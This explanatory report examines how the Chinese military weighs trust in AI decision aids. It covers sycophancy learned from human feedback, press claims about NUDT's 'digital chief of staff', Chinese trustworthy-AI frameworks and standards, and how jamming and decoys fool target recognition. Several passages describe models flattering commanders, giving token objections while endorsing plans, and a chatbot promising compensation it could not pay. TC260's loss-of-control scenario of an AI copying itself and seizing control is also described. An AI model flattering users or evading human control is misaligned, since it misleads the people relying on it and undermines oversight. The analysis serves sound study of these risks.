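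The purges may also make officers less willing to decide. An article in Small Wars Journal describes lower-level PLA officers passing decisions upwards to avoid political risk, because they know their superiors can see the same screens. If three battalions each pass eight proposals a minute to one brigade commander, he has 2.5 seconds for each. It would also be unclear which officer was "the commander", because a battalion officer who could have checked the target would have handed the decision to someone who could not.

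Lim adds that frightened officers may send up false reports, which become data for the AI. People compile readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records, so software that advises commanders on these matters is more exposed to false data than software that recognises ships in radar images. He found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles on AI and data quality, and separate warnings about fabrication. The Chinese term for faked data, 数据造假, appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. None of the writers linked the purges to false reports that might corrupt military AI. Lim accepts that they may see the problem but be unable to publish it.

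NUDT's program has a related "cold start" problem, which its developers admit, according to Digi24. It lacks a baseline for advising a commander who is new or has no recorded history of decisions. The purges have mostly removed generals, and this program works with battalions, so the effect may be small. But each general's replacement leaves a post to fill, and a run of promotions could eventually give battalions new commanders too, who would need advice most and have the least experience to judge it by.

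## Trust between commanders and machines

A newly promoted commander has to decide how much to rely on a program he hardly knows. He can make a mistake by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice, and *PLA Daily* complained about both mistakes within a month in 2026.

An officer can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Some of the best evidence of too much trust comes from a study of civilians by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026 and reported by UDN. The researchers had 2,405 people recall a recent dispute with a friend or relative and discuss it with a chatbot. After one short conversation, people who received flattering replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also rated the flattering models as highly trustworthy. The effect may be smaller for staff officers, who have more practice at comparing sources.

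Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it is not. Trust has to match the system's reliability in each case. An officer who trusts a program moderately everywhere may judge its average accuracy correctly and still rely on it in wooded terrain, where it mistakes every tractor for a tank.

An officer may also follow a program's advice without trusting it, because he has only a few seconds to decide or because he would have to write a report if he refused. How often officers accept advice is therefore not a reliable measure of trust on its own.

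### New equipment in storage

According to Tiền Phong, a *PLA Daily* article of 18 May 2026 described units where soldiers lacked confidence in their new systems and worked poorly with them. Some units had not studied how the equipment worked, while others treated it as a "treasure" and kept it carefully in storage. The author warned that equipment nobody can operate is just cold lumps of steel, and told commanders to learn more science, use the equipment boldly and train in harsher conditions.

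Tiền Phong calls such a warning rare because Chinese state media usually show off new weapons. An official newspaper has little reason to invent an embarrassing fault, so the problem probably exists. The article names no units and does not indicate how common the problem is.

It is also unclear how much of this is distrust of AI. The article covers new weapons of all kinds, though many are unmanned or intelligent. A unit that stores a drone as a treasure may think highly of it, and its commander may just fear the inquiry if a recruit crashes it. In that case, a spare drone would help him more than being told to have confidence.

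In a journal article of August 2025, researchers in the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department described a "trust crisis" over black-box algorithms and a "traditional" military system that resists adopting AI. Colville, who summarises the article in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, cautions that the PLA may have allowed its publication to send a signal to outsiders or to mislead them.

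These explanations call for different remedies. Practice will help officers who distrust a program because they have never used it. If they distrust it because it is a black box, practice can show them how often it is right but not why. The advice to be bold also makes sense only if the equipment deserves confidence. A unit that had tried its drones under jamming and seen them fail would be right not to use them.

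A *PLA Daily* report of 16 October 2026 by Zhang Kejin and colleagues, *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, shows what useful practice might look like. At a Rocket Force brigade, software copies the movements of real troops and equipment into a simulated battle against a computer-controlled enemy. In the session the reporters watched, an unidentified aircraft approached at a height of 1,000 metres. One crew tried to jam its data link, and the exercise staff announced that the jamming had failed. When another crew got the aircraft in their sights, it was a kilometre away. The first crew learned something about when not to rely on its jammer that it could not have learned from a successful demonstration.

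The brigade used to score its exercises partly on impressions, but its software now shows which crew reacted slowly and where coordination broke down. The reporters say this training pushes soldiers to learn exactly what their equipment can do, but that depends on how well the simulation matches the equipment. If its builders guessed wrong about which aircraft can resist jamming, the crews will learn precise but false information about their equipment. The reporters do not mention anyone checking the scoring software.

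Officers who have never fought can also trust a program's advice too much, because they have little experience to judge it by. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, argues that China has turned to AI wargames and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience, and that relying on them in command is risky.

### How a model learns to flatter

On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily* published an article on AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. According to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the article's author blamed how developers train models and the feedback people give them.

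The state broadcaster CCTV had explained the mechanism a day earlier in *如何避免AI大模型“顺着你说”？* ("How to stop AI models going along with what you say"). Today's main models all depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those that score well. People tend to give higher marks to answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree.

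Tian Tian, who works on AI safety, told CCTV that models now rarely get clear factual questions wrong, such as whether the Sun or the Moon is closer to the Earth, but are more likely to follow the user's preference when a question is ambiguous. This is a problem for a headquarters, because a question such as whether the enemy will attack from the north remains ambiguous until the attack happens.

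CCTV gave the example of a Mr Li from Hebei, who said he lost 600 yuan by following a chatbot's advice on changing an air ticket. When he complained, the chatbot promised to compensate him and asked for his payment code. After he pointed out that it could not send him money, it drafted a lawsuit against itself.

The *PLA Daily* author wrote that the dangers in the armed forces "far exceed those in daily life". The PLA is bringing generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. A flattering model could enclose an officer in an "information cocoon", distort assessments to support a choice he has already made, and leave out the alternatives. The author expected more misjudgements, losses and unintended damage. A 2026 summary by the Arabic service of Sputnik, the Russian news agency, also warns that officers who trust a model too much check it less and gradually lose their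 independent judgement.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his plan is sound, and asks a model for its opinion. An impartial model approves 80 per cent of sound plans and 20 per cent of unsound ones. If it approves his plan, the chance that the plan is sound rises to:

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) ≈ 86 per cent

A flattering model approves 95 per cent of sound plans and 80 per cent of unsound ones. Its approval raises the chance only to:

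0.57 / (0.57 + 0.32) ≈ 64 per cent

The commander has learned almost nothing, but he may feel just as reassured. An objection from either model would lower the chance to about 27 per cent. The flattering model's objections are therefore as informative as the impartial model's, but it objects only a quarter as often.

### Assumptions, counter-evidence and second opinions

According to Sputnik's summary, the PLA's recommendations include better algorithms, institutional supervision and training in critical thinking. Under these recommendations, a model's output in sensitive tasks should include its basic assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, the alternatives and the level of risk. People should review the output, and different models should be used to check each other's results, before a human makes the final decision.

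Western researchers had already discussed the problem. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examined sycophancy in the AI that armies use for targeting and planning. Kwik's employer, the Asser Institute (2025), says he recommends better design and training, both of which are also on the Chinese list.

Suppose the commander expects an attack from the north. A model that followed the recommendations might state that it assumes the southern bridge is still down, that a scout saw tracks leading south, and that his plan leaves the southern road open. Any of these might make him reconsider. But a model that has learned to agree with him can also fill in the form with weak objections and endorse the plan anyway. The planted note used to expose unfaithful reasoning would help detect this too. If the model's conclusion changes with a note about which attack the commander expects, it is still flattering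 him despite the form.

Human reviewers have a similar weakness. Staff officers have careers to protect and may flatter a general as much as any software does, especially during a purge. A reviewer will be more useful if they do not know which plan the general prefers.

Cross-checking between models works better against a different fault, hallucination, in which a model produces convincing but false facts. Two models are unlikely to make up the same false fact, so comparing their answers should expose many such errors. Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer linked to the Chengdu institute that is designing China's J-36 fighter, recommends cross-checking against hallucination, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Навіть Китай не довіряє своєму ШІ*. He fears that a language model will make up the frequencies of enemy radars or the range of enemy missiles, and that engineers will design the aircraft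 around these figures. He also wants developers to restrict models to verified military data.

Flattery is harder to catch by checking one model against another, because developers may have trained both on human approval and both may have read the commander's opinion. Suppose each model endorses 80 per cent of unsound plans. Both will endorse 64 per cent of them if their mistakes are independent, but 80 per cent if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second model adds nothing.

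Leaving the commander's opinion out of the prompt would probably help more than using a second model. Tian similarly advises ordinary users to ask neutral questions that don't presuppose an answer. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told CCTV that developers who rely on human feedback can reduce flattery but probably cannot eliminate it.

The May article tells soldiers to be bold with their machines, mainly weapons and equipment, while the June article tells them to be suspicious of models that generate opinions. The two are compatible, since a battalion could easily have too little confidence in its drones and too much in its chatbot. Its officers need a way to find out how much to trust each system.

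### The digital chief of staff

NUDT's test of its "digital chief of staff" might have provided an example. According to Digi24, the five officers in the simulated beach landing had served for an average of 12 years and had research experience in amphibious warfare. The press accounts, most of which rely on the South China Morning Post, disagree about the result.

The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* and the Ukrainian magazine Focus both report that the AI decided 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. DonanımHaber reports that the AI shortened the decision cycle by 43 per cent. Digi24 and Ageev each report both that the AI decided 43 per cent faster and that it let the human commanders act 43 per cent faster than before.

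These claims describe different experiments. One compares the machine's speed with the officers', while the other compares officers who have the machine's help with officers who do not, which is the comparison that matters if the machine is meant to advise. A program can finish first and still slow the headquarters down if the officers then spend ten minutes arguing about its answer. The arithmetic also differs, because a ten-minute cycle that becomes 43 per cent shorter takes 5.7 minutes, while a team that works 43 per cent faster needs about 7.

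The figure seems slightly more likely to come from a comparison between assisted and unassisted officers. The more detailed accounts tie it to the decision cycle, and a headline writer could easily turn that into a race. Counting the accounts on each side would not settle the question, because they share a source.

The accounts also disagree about what the 90 per cent figure measures. The Defense Post applies it to identifying relevant information, and Digi24, Focus and DonanımHaber to recalling vital data under jamming. Ageev gives it first as accuracy and then as general effectiveness. The confusion may come from the machine-learning term "recall", which refers to the share of relevant items that a program finds rather than to memory. If the researchers were reporting recall in this sense, the program found more than 90 of every 100 things the commander needed to know. It might also have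 flagged hundreds of things he did not need, since a program that flags everything has perfect recall. Except perhaps on Ageev's reading, the figure does not mean that the program's advice was right nine times out of ten.

None of the accounts mentions a measure of trust. To measure it, the researchers would have had to record how often the officers accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Speed is a poor substitute, because officers can decide fastest by accepting all the advice they get.

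In a better test, each officer would write down his own decision, see the program's advice and then decide again. The researchers would deliberately include some wrong advice. They would also need more than five officers, because even if all five rejected a piece of wrong advice, the share of similar officers who would reject it could be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

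The program needs a record of the commander's past decisions, which suggests that it adapts to him. A good chief of staff does the same, but software that does it might present the commander's own habits to him as advice. There is some evidence against this. Digi24 reports that the program matches its suggestions to established military procedures, and in the landing it pointed out a gap in what the commander knew about the enemy reserves.

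Publicity can also distort trust. The 1001rss headline *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* would give an officer more confidence than a test with five people in one kind of battle can support. Chieh Chung was more modest, telling UDN that the command tool tried out in battalions, which seems to be the same system, could serve as a front-line commander's chief of staff once the technology matures.

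### When to follow a system that can be jammed

Suppose a program advises a commander on whether approaching vehicles are hostile. It is right 90 per cent of the time without jamming and 60 per cent with it. The commander is right 75 per cent of the time in either case, and the enemy jams half the time.

| Rule | Without jamming | With jamming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the program | 90% | 60% | 75% |
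| Always follow the commander's own judgement | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the program only without jamming | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Follow the program only with jamming | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

Complete trust and complete distrust give the same result. A commander who hears only that the program is 75 per cent accurate has a true figure that he cannot use. Following the program only without jamming is calibrated trust, and it gains 7.5 percentage points although neither the program nor the commander has improved. To manage it, he must know:

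- how accurate the program is with and without jamming;
- how accurate he is himself in each condition;
- whether the enemy is jamming the program now.

Testers can supply the program's accuracy for this table if they score jammed and unjammed trials separately. They would need about 150 jammed decisions from the program and 150 from officers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between accuracies of 60 and 75 per cent. The press accounts of NUDT's test don't contain enough data to fill in the table, because they give a figure for the program under jamming but none for the program without jamming or for officers on the same task.

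Commanders seldom know their own accuracy, and they may remember overruling the machine correctly better than they remember overruling it wrongly. It is also generous to assume that a commander stays 75 per cent accurate under jamming, because jamming cuts off his reports too. If it lowered his accuracy to 55 per cent, he should follow the program even under jamming, since the program's 60 per cent would still be better. The brigade that uses software to find its slow crews could keep similar records of its commanders' decisions.

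Whether the program is being jammed at a given moment is the hardest thing to know, because the enemy has a say in it. Suppose a warning light comes on in a share *d* of jammed cases and, by mistake, in a share *f* of the others. If the commander follows the program whenever the light is off, his overall accuracy is:

0.75 + 0.075 × (d − f)

A perfect light gives 82.5 per cent. A light that catches 80 per cent of the jamming and gives false alarms 10 per cent of the time gives 80.25 per cent. A light that comes on at random gives 75 per cent, no better than having no light. Believable false signals may fail to trigger the light, and the commander will then follow the program where it is weakest.

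The warning light helps most when the enemy jams about half the time. If the enemy jams only a tenth of the time, always following the program gives 87 per cent, and a perfect light adds 1.5 points. An army that trains mostly without jamming could therefore conclude that the light is hardly worth having, and learn its value only in a war.

The commander also needs to know how likely the program is to be right when it disagrees with him. If he and the program make their mistakes independently, the program is right in 75 per cent of their disagreements without jamming, but in only a third of them with jamming. When they agree, they are right about 96 per cent of the time without jamming and 82 per cent with it. These figures assume that the program has no access to his answer. If it does, and its training has led it to favor answers its user already holds, their agreement is much weaker evidence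 that they are right. He should write down his own answer before he looks at the screen, and keep it from the program until the program has given its own.

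## How Chinese civilian documents define trustworthy AI

Several Chinese civilian documents set out what makes AI trustworthy (可信), most of them written with companies and their customers in mind. One of them, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, tells users in government departments and other key sectors to record when they reject an AI decision and to analyse the disagreements. A commander who wants to know when to trust a program needs the same kind of record.

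### From "responsible" to "trustworthy"

Chinese accounts usually credit He Jifeng, a computer scientist known for his work on provably correct software, with introducing the term "trustworthy AI" in China in 2017. The term took longer to appear in official documents. In June 2019 a national expert committee issued its *Governance Principles for New-Generation AI*, subtitled "developing responsible AI". The eight principles include fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and being "safe and controllable" (安全可控), but not trustworthiness. In September 2021 the same committee published the *Ethical Norms for New-Generation AI*, which made "ensure controllable and trustworthy" (确保可控可信) one of six basic requirements.

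CAICT and JD Explore Academy published their *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) two months before those norms. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a state think tank, and JD Explore Academy is the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) called the paper China's first high-profile white paper on trustworthy AI.

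The preface quotes Xi telling the Politburo in October 2018 to ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable, much the same formula that Wen and Yang later quoted in *PLA Daily*. It then credits the G20, the European Union and the United States with making trustworthy AI a global goal. CAICT and JD thus combined an international term with a Party phrase, and added several properties that the phrase lacks, such as explainability.

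The term still appeals partly because of its foreign connection. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily readers that the second version of TC260's framework responds to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI".

### The white paper's list

According to CAICT and JD, trustworthy AI is:

- reliable and controllable;
- transparent and explainable;
- protective of data;
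- clear about who is responsible;
- diverse and inclusive.

Other Chinese specialists give different lists. The survey *Trustworthy AI*, by Bo Li, Bowen Zhou and others, lists eight items: robustness, generalization, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy and accountability. Cheng and Peng (2023), in *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System*, list three: explainability, non-discrimination and data security.

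Only explainability, fairness and some form of data protection appear in all three lists. Controllability appears only in the white paper's list, so a Chinese engineer can call a system trustworthy without implying that anyone can stop it. Zeng and Zheng's five military requirements omit controllability, fairness and data protection, so explainability is the only property that all four lists name outright.

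The white paper's strongest advice to companies is about data. CAICT and JD recommend wider use of federated learning, in which several organizations train one model without pooling their records, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. They also want more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence.

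TC260's framework of September 2024 gives companies and users more specific duties. The committee sorted most of them by who must carry them out (developers, service providers or users) and the rest by risk, so matching them to the white paper's properties is only approximate:

| Property | What TC260 asks for |
|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Test in varied scenarios, keep a minimum level of function under faults or attack, be able to restore an earlier version, and keep the system under human control |
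| Transparent and explainable | Publish what the product can and cannot do, and prepare explanations for decisions with a significant impact |
| Data protection | Follow the rules on collecting, using and deleting personal information |
| Clear responsibility | Be able to trace responsibility back to every AI model inside the product |
| Diverse and inclusive | Train on diverse data, and check models and outputs for discrimination |

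The rule about earlier versions would help Zeng and Zheng's programme of rapid updates. Keeping a minimum level of function under attack is a more realistic goal than zero errors.

### Unexplainable models and loss of control

TC260 puts poor explainability first among the risks that come from models themselves. It argues that deep learning works as a black or "grey" box, so nobody can predict or trace its outputs. This makes it hard to correct errors quickly or find who is accountable when something goes wrong.

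As a remedy, TC260 calls for clear explanations of a system's internal structure, reasoning logic, interfaces and results. This is close to Zeng and Zheng's demand for clear decision logic and checkable reasoning, but TC260 also calls for explanations "accurately reflecting the process" behind the result, so a merely plausible explanation would not be enough. TC260 also pairs explainability with predictability, which Zeng and Zheng leave out.

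The committee sets no test for any of this. It asks developers to keep improving and calls for more research, which suggests it knew the methods were not ready. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in a paper on AI ethics and governance technology in China, had already judged explainable AI and related techniques too immature for wide commercial use.

The 2024 framework uses "loss of control" in two senses. The ordinary sense covers failures after misuse or an outside attack, for example in self-driving cars. The other covers a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. In TC260's table of countermeasures, the only technical measure against this second danger is to give AI in key sectors efficient emergency controls. This is a weak defence, because a system trying to seize control would presumably try to disable those controls.

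TC260 gave the subject more attention in version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, the European standards expert posted to China, reports that the new version keeps the same overall structure but divides risks into finer categories and adds a system for grading them. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) reports that it has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The appendix begins with loss of control and calls on designers to build human control into the critical stages of a system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". It suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

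This resembles *PLA Daily*'s position on the human commander, but the newspaper's argument depends on who can bear responsibility for war, whereas TC260 worries that a system may escape its users' control. A commander who accepts the blame for a strike he had no time to check might meet the newspaper's standard, but he would not meet TC260's if the strike was a critical stage. Somebody would still have to decide which stages are critical.

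Version 2.0 also adds a governing principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He wrote this on the website of the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that guided the framework, so his praise is not independent.

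Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the official announcement, which describes the goal as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem. The announcement uses "trustworthy" where Xi's formula had "reliable". The change may be only stylistic, but it shows how easily the broader word can replace the narrower one.

The framework is not directly binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for such standards four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025.

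The term remained in use in 2026, though less often as the main heading. In January CAICT issued a report on AI safety governance (2026) that lists the 2021 white paper among its foundations but has "safety" in its title. CAICT argues that AI is harder to test for safety than ordinary networks and data, and that industry urgently needs an overall plan of action. In April the industry ministry and nine other departments published trial rules on ethics review, which Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) presented as a framework for trustworthy AI. These are probably the ethics-review rules that Wen and Yang mentioned in *PLA Daily* three months later.

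### A loan model and a target-recognition model

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan, and an army uses one to tell tanks from civilian trucks in drone video. The white paper's list, with its paired items separated, applies to them as follows:

| Property | Loan model | Target-recognition model | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Predicts repayment in a recession as well as in a boom | Recognises tanks in smoke and among decoys | Carries over |
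| Controllable | Staff can reverse a decision even after it takes effect | An officer can step in only before impact | Carries over, with a deadline |
| Transparent | Customers know what the model takes into account | Operators and testers know, but the enemy must not | Changes meaning |
| Explainable | A refused applicant gets a reason to contest | An operator gets a reason to check | Changes meaning |
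| Data protection | Customers' records stay private | Training pictures stay secret and free of tampering | Changes meaning |
| Clear responsibility | The applicant knows where to complain | The army knows who approved the strike | Carries over inside the army |
| Diverse and inclusive | The model treats similar applicants alike | The model has learned from vehicles in every region | Mostly falls away |

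**Reliability** means much the same for the bank and the army, but the bank can check it far more easily. If it makes 10,000 loans a month and 3 per cent go bad, it has 300 mistakes a month to learn from, while an army at peace has almost none. Both also face people who try to deceive them. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang 2023), a set of CAICT slides, mentions a reported test in which specially made glasses fooled face recognition and unlocked 19 phones.

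Explanations of civilian and military AI decisions are meant for different people. Wang's slides set the algorithmic black box against the user's "right to know", so the bank has a duty to explain its decisions to the customer. Wu, Huang and Gong warn that biased lending algorithms may refuse people unfairly. A refused applicant who learns that a payslip was missing can send it in and still get the loan. The driver of a truck that a drone mistakes for a tank can't correct the error, so any explanation that might save him has to reach the officer before the strike and help the officer decide.

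**Transparency** is riskier in military use because an enemy can exploit what is disclosed. A bank can safely announce that unpaid debts lower an applicant's score, since someone who pays off debts to raise the score becomes a better customer. If an army announced that its model identifies targets by their long gun barrels, the enemy could put drainpipes on trucks as decoys, and the army would soon be bombing them.

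Federated learning, one of the white paper's two main techniques for data protection, could suit an army because units could train a shared model without sending all their video over links that an enemy might intercept. However, an enemy who broke into one unit's computers could corrupt the training for every unit.

Differential privacy is a worse fit. In its standard form, adding *k* records to the training data can multiply the chance of any particular result by at most e^(kε), where ε is a privacy setting and a lower value gives more privacy. This does little harm to a bank, because thousands of borrowers show each important pattern. But suppose the army has only three pictures of a new missile launcher and sets ε at 0.5. If training without those pictures had a 5 per cent chance of producing a model that recognises the launcher, then training with them has a chance of at most:

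0.05 × e^(3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22, or 22 per cent

The noise that hides one customer's debts would also hide the launcher.

**Fairness** changes the most. Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of dependable borrowers in the city and 15 per cent in the countryside. That gap is itself unjust, and some people would consider a rate of 10 per cent for both groups an improvement. Now suppose the army's model mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for tanks in the north and 6 per cent in the south, because its developers trained it mainly on northern trucks. If both regions have the same number of civilian trucks, a rate of 3.5 per cent everywhere would be no improvement, because the total number of mistakes would stay the same. The army has to lower the southern rate.

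The remedy is the diverse training data that TC260 recommends. Part of the property defined in civilian documents therefore carries over to military AI as a rule about training data, where it protects civilians from attack.

For military AI, **responsibility** would still be a question of who approved what. TC260's rule about tracing responsibility through every model in a product would be useful to an army that distils small models from a large one. The white paper's proposal for commercial insurance would not work for military AI. Insurers can price wrongly refused loans because they are frequent and cost money, but insurers usually exclude damage from war.

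**Control** has more serious drawbacks in battle than in civilian use. TC260 wants users in key sectors to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A bank's customers wait longer for an answer when it switches, but an army may lose the speed for which it bought the system, perhaps while the enemy keeps its own system running.

### Whether the documents cover the armed forces

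The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. TC260's 2024 framework has no such exclusion, but it also does not mention the armed forces' own use of AI.

The framework treats weapons as things the wrong people might obtain. TC260 warns that AI could let people without expert training make and use "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles". It recommends tracing how customers use AI "to prevent high-risk application scenarios such as manufacturing of weapons of mass destruction", and its list of those weapons includes missiles. Read literally, this would stop the PLA's own suppliers from using AI to build missiles, which TC260 is very unlikely to have intended. Most likely, the committee was not thinking about the PLA. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, also classifies the framework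 as applying mainly to the private sector.

TC260 comes closest to the military demands in a clause telling users to make sure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control". It addresses the clause to key sectors "such as government departments", critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety or health. This open-ended list could include the military, but nothing in the clause requires the military to follow it.

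The 2021 ethical norms have a wider scope. Article 2 applies them to "natural persons, legal persons and other related institutions" (自然人、法人和其他相关机构等) that manage, develop, supply or use AI. It makes no exception for the PLA, but the norms are ethical guidance, and a military unit could probably ignore them without penalty. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 again discusses weapons as dangerous knowledge that terrorists might acquire.

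The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2023 and submitted again to a United Nations panel on science and technology (China, 2025), does address military AI directly. It asks all countries, and major powers especially, to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using AI in the military field. TC260 wrote its 2024 framework to carry out the initiative and turned much of it into duties for companies and their users, but none of those duties corresponds to the request about military AI.

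## Standards committees and the passage of definitions to the military

None of the civilian documents binds the PLA, but their definitions could reach it through technical standards, which companies, universities and state institutes write together. A PLA university helped write China's national standard on AI terms. Defence-industry engineers have since reworded several of its definitions, one to cover interference by an adversary. It is much less clear whether the PLA uses any of these definitions when it buys or tests a weapon.

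### Who writes the standards

Three committees matter most. The National Information Technology Standardization Technical Committee (TC28) covers computing in general, and its AI subcommittee, SC42, has the same number as the international AI subcommittee it works alongside. TC260 covers cybersecurity and wrote the safety framework for companies and their users. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's AI committee writes standards for the industries the ministry supervises.

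TC28 manages the National Standardization Administration's *Information technology* (2022), designated GB/T 41867-2022, which defines common AI terms and took effect on 1 May 2023. GB stands for *guobiao* (national standard) and T for *tuijian* (recommended). A recommended standard is not binding by itself, but a company that promises in a contract to meet one must do so. If a PLA buyer wrote "explainable, as GB/T 41867 defines it" into a contract, the supplier could not substitute its own definition.

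A terminology standard requires little. The drafters meant this one to help people understand concepts and exchange information, and to support research, teaching and applications. They put reliability and robustness among the terms on safety and ethics. But a supplier could sell a program that misses half the tanks and still use the word "reliability" correctly, because a definition doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

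### Civilian definitions beside the military wordings

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), published three months before the Chinese standard. It divides trustworthiness into robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness. Controllability is therefore a normal part of trustworthy AI in international usage, although some Chinese specialists omit it.

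The Tsinghua CISS glossary cites both standards as sources for its entry on explainability, and the Chinese one for its entry on reliability. Its working group reworded what it borrowed, so the entries show how Chinese specialists, including two NUDT professors, understand the terms.

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, published two standards in late 2025, *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* and *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems*. Both are group standards (团体标准), which are voluntary and which a society can issue on its own.

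The table sets the glossary and the society's two standards beside the requirements for military algorithms that Zeng and Zheng listed in *PLA Daily*:

| Term | Tsinghua CISS glossary | Command-and-control society | *PLA Daily*, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Shows people its reasoning, decisions and predictions clearly enough for them to understand and trust the result | Gives people reasons they can understand for a decision or output | Clear decision logic, and reasoning that people can trace and check |
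| Reliability | Keeps working as intended in varied conditions, resists attack to some degree and has a fallback | Keeps performance within an acceptable range despite shifting data, adversarial interference or failed parts | High reliability and zero tolerance of error |
| Controllability | People can guide, supervise, interrupt or end what it does, and remain responsible | No definition of its own, but a measure of how fast a person takes over | One mention, outside the five requirements |
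| Trustworthiness | Umbrella term that includes all of the above, plus transparency, predictability and fairness | No definition of its own | Not a requirement |
| Deception | Falls under resistance to attack | Tests with altered inputs and deceived sensors | A separate requirement |
| Interference | Not named | Part of reliability | A separate requirement |
| Privacy | Part of trustworthy AI | Has its own assessment | Absent |
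| Fairness | Part of trustworthy AI | Has its own measure | Absent |

Explainability is the closest match. According to the glossary, an explanation should give understandable reasons for a decision but need not defend its "necessary superior characteristics". This awkward phrase apparently means that the explanation need not prove the decision was the best one. A program that mistook a decoy for a launcher could therefore meet the definition by clearly explaining why it did so. Zeng and Zheng's demand for "checkable" reasoning is stricter.

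The society's engineers value explanations for diagnosing faults, building trust and establishing responsibility after an accident. They also offer something that Zeng and Zheng do not, a way to score an explanation. Testers take pairs of very similar inputs and calculate:

consistency = 1 − average of (difference between the explanations ÷ difference between the inputs)

If two drone pictures of the same vehicle differ by 0.10 on some scale and their heat maps differ by 0.02, the pair scores 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 0.8. But a model that produced the same heat map for every picture would score a perfect 1, even if the map had little to do with its decisions, because the formula measures only how stable the explanations are. The society partly makes up for this by having experts review whether the model relies on real causes or on accidental patterns, such as the mud around a launcher.

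The definitions of **reliability** differ more. The civilian glossary already expects some resistance to malicious attack, but Zeng and Zheng give this more emphasis by making resistance to deception and interference separate requirements. A tester therefore cannot hide a weakness against decoys behind a good average score.

They also drop the fallback, which the glossary treats as part of reliability. The society's engineers want fallbacks throughout, including at least one stable earlier version of a model. They also require fault tolerance, which a literal reading of "zero fault tolerance" would rule out. Their definition of reliability allows errors within "an acceptable range", and one of their measures is the share of requests on which the software fails. They set no maximum for this share, so the buyer must decide what is acceptable.

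The civilian wording on **controllability** is stronger than the military wording. Under the glossary's definition, which covers research, deployment and use, people should be able to suspend or end what a system is doing. The functional-safety engineers measure how long a person takes to make a stable, effective correction after the system requests help. This measure is useful for a self-driving car that can detect that it is lost, but less useful for a weapon that makes an error with high confidence, because the weapon would not request help.

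The five military requirements omit privacy and fairness, but defence engineers may still consider them. The functional-safety standard includes differential privacy and a formula for comparing error rates between groups of people. The standard's example is a pedestrian detector that must not work worse for people with a particular skin colour or style of dress. An army could use the same formula to check whether its program mistakes civilians in traditional robes for soldiers more often than it does other civilians.

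The glossary also limits **transparency**, which must not harm national interests or the interests of anyone with a stake in the system. An army could cite this clause when refusing to publish how its target-recognition program works.

### Where the definitions have travelled

Similar vocabulary does not prove that the PLA took its terms from civilian committees. Engineers everywhere want reliable systems, and civilian and military authors both quote Xi's phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", so the two sides may have taken the same words from the same speech. A shared author, a citation or copied wording would be better evidence.

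The PLA's NUDT was one of about 50 organizations that drafted GB/T 41867. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does a good deal of defence research, and an aviation-industry standards institute also took part, as did Huawei, Baidu, IBM's Chinese subsidiary, the appliance maker Haier and a medical university. NUDT's influence on the standard is unproven, because there were so many drafters and the National Standardization Administration does not record who proposed which definition. Some NUDT staff probably know the standard well and use its terms when they teach.

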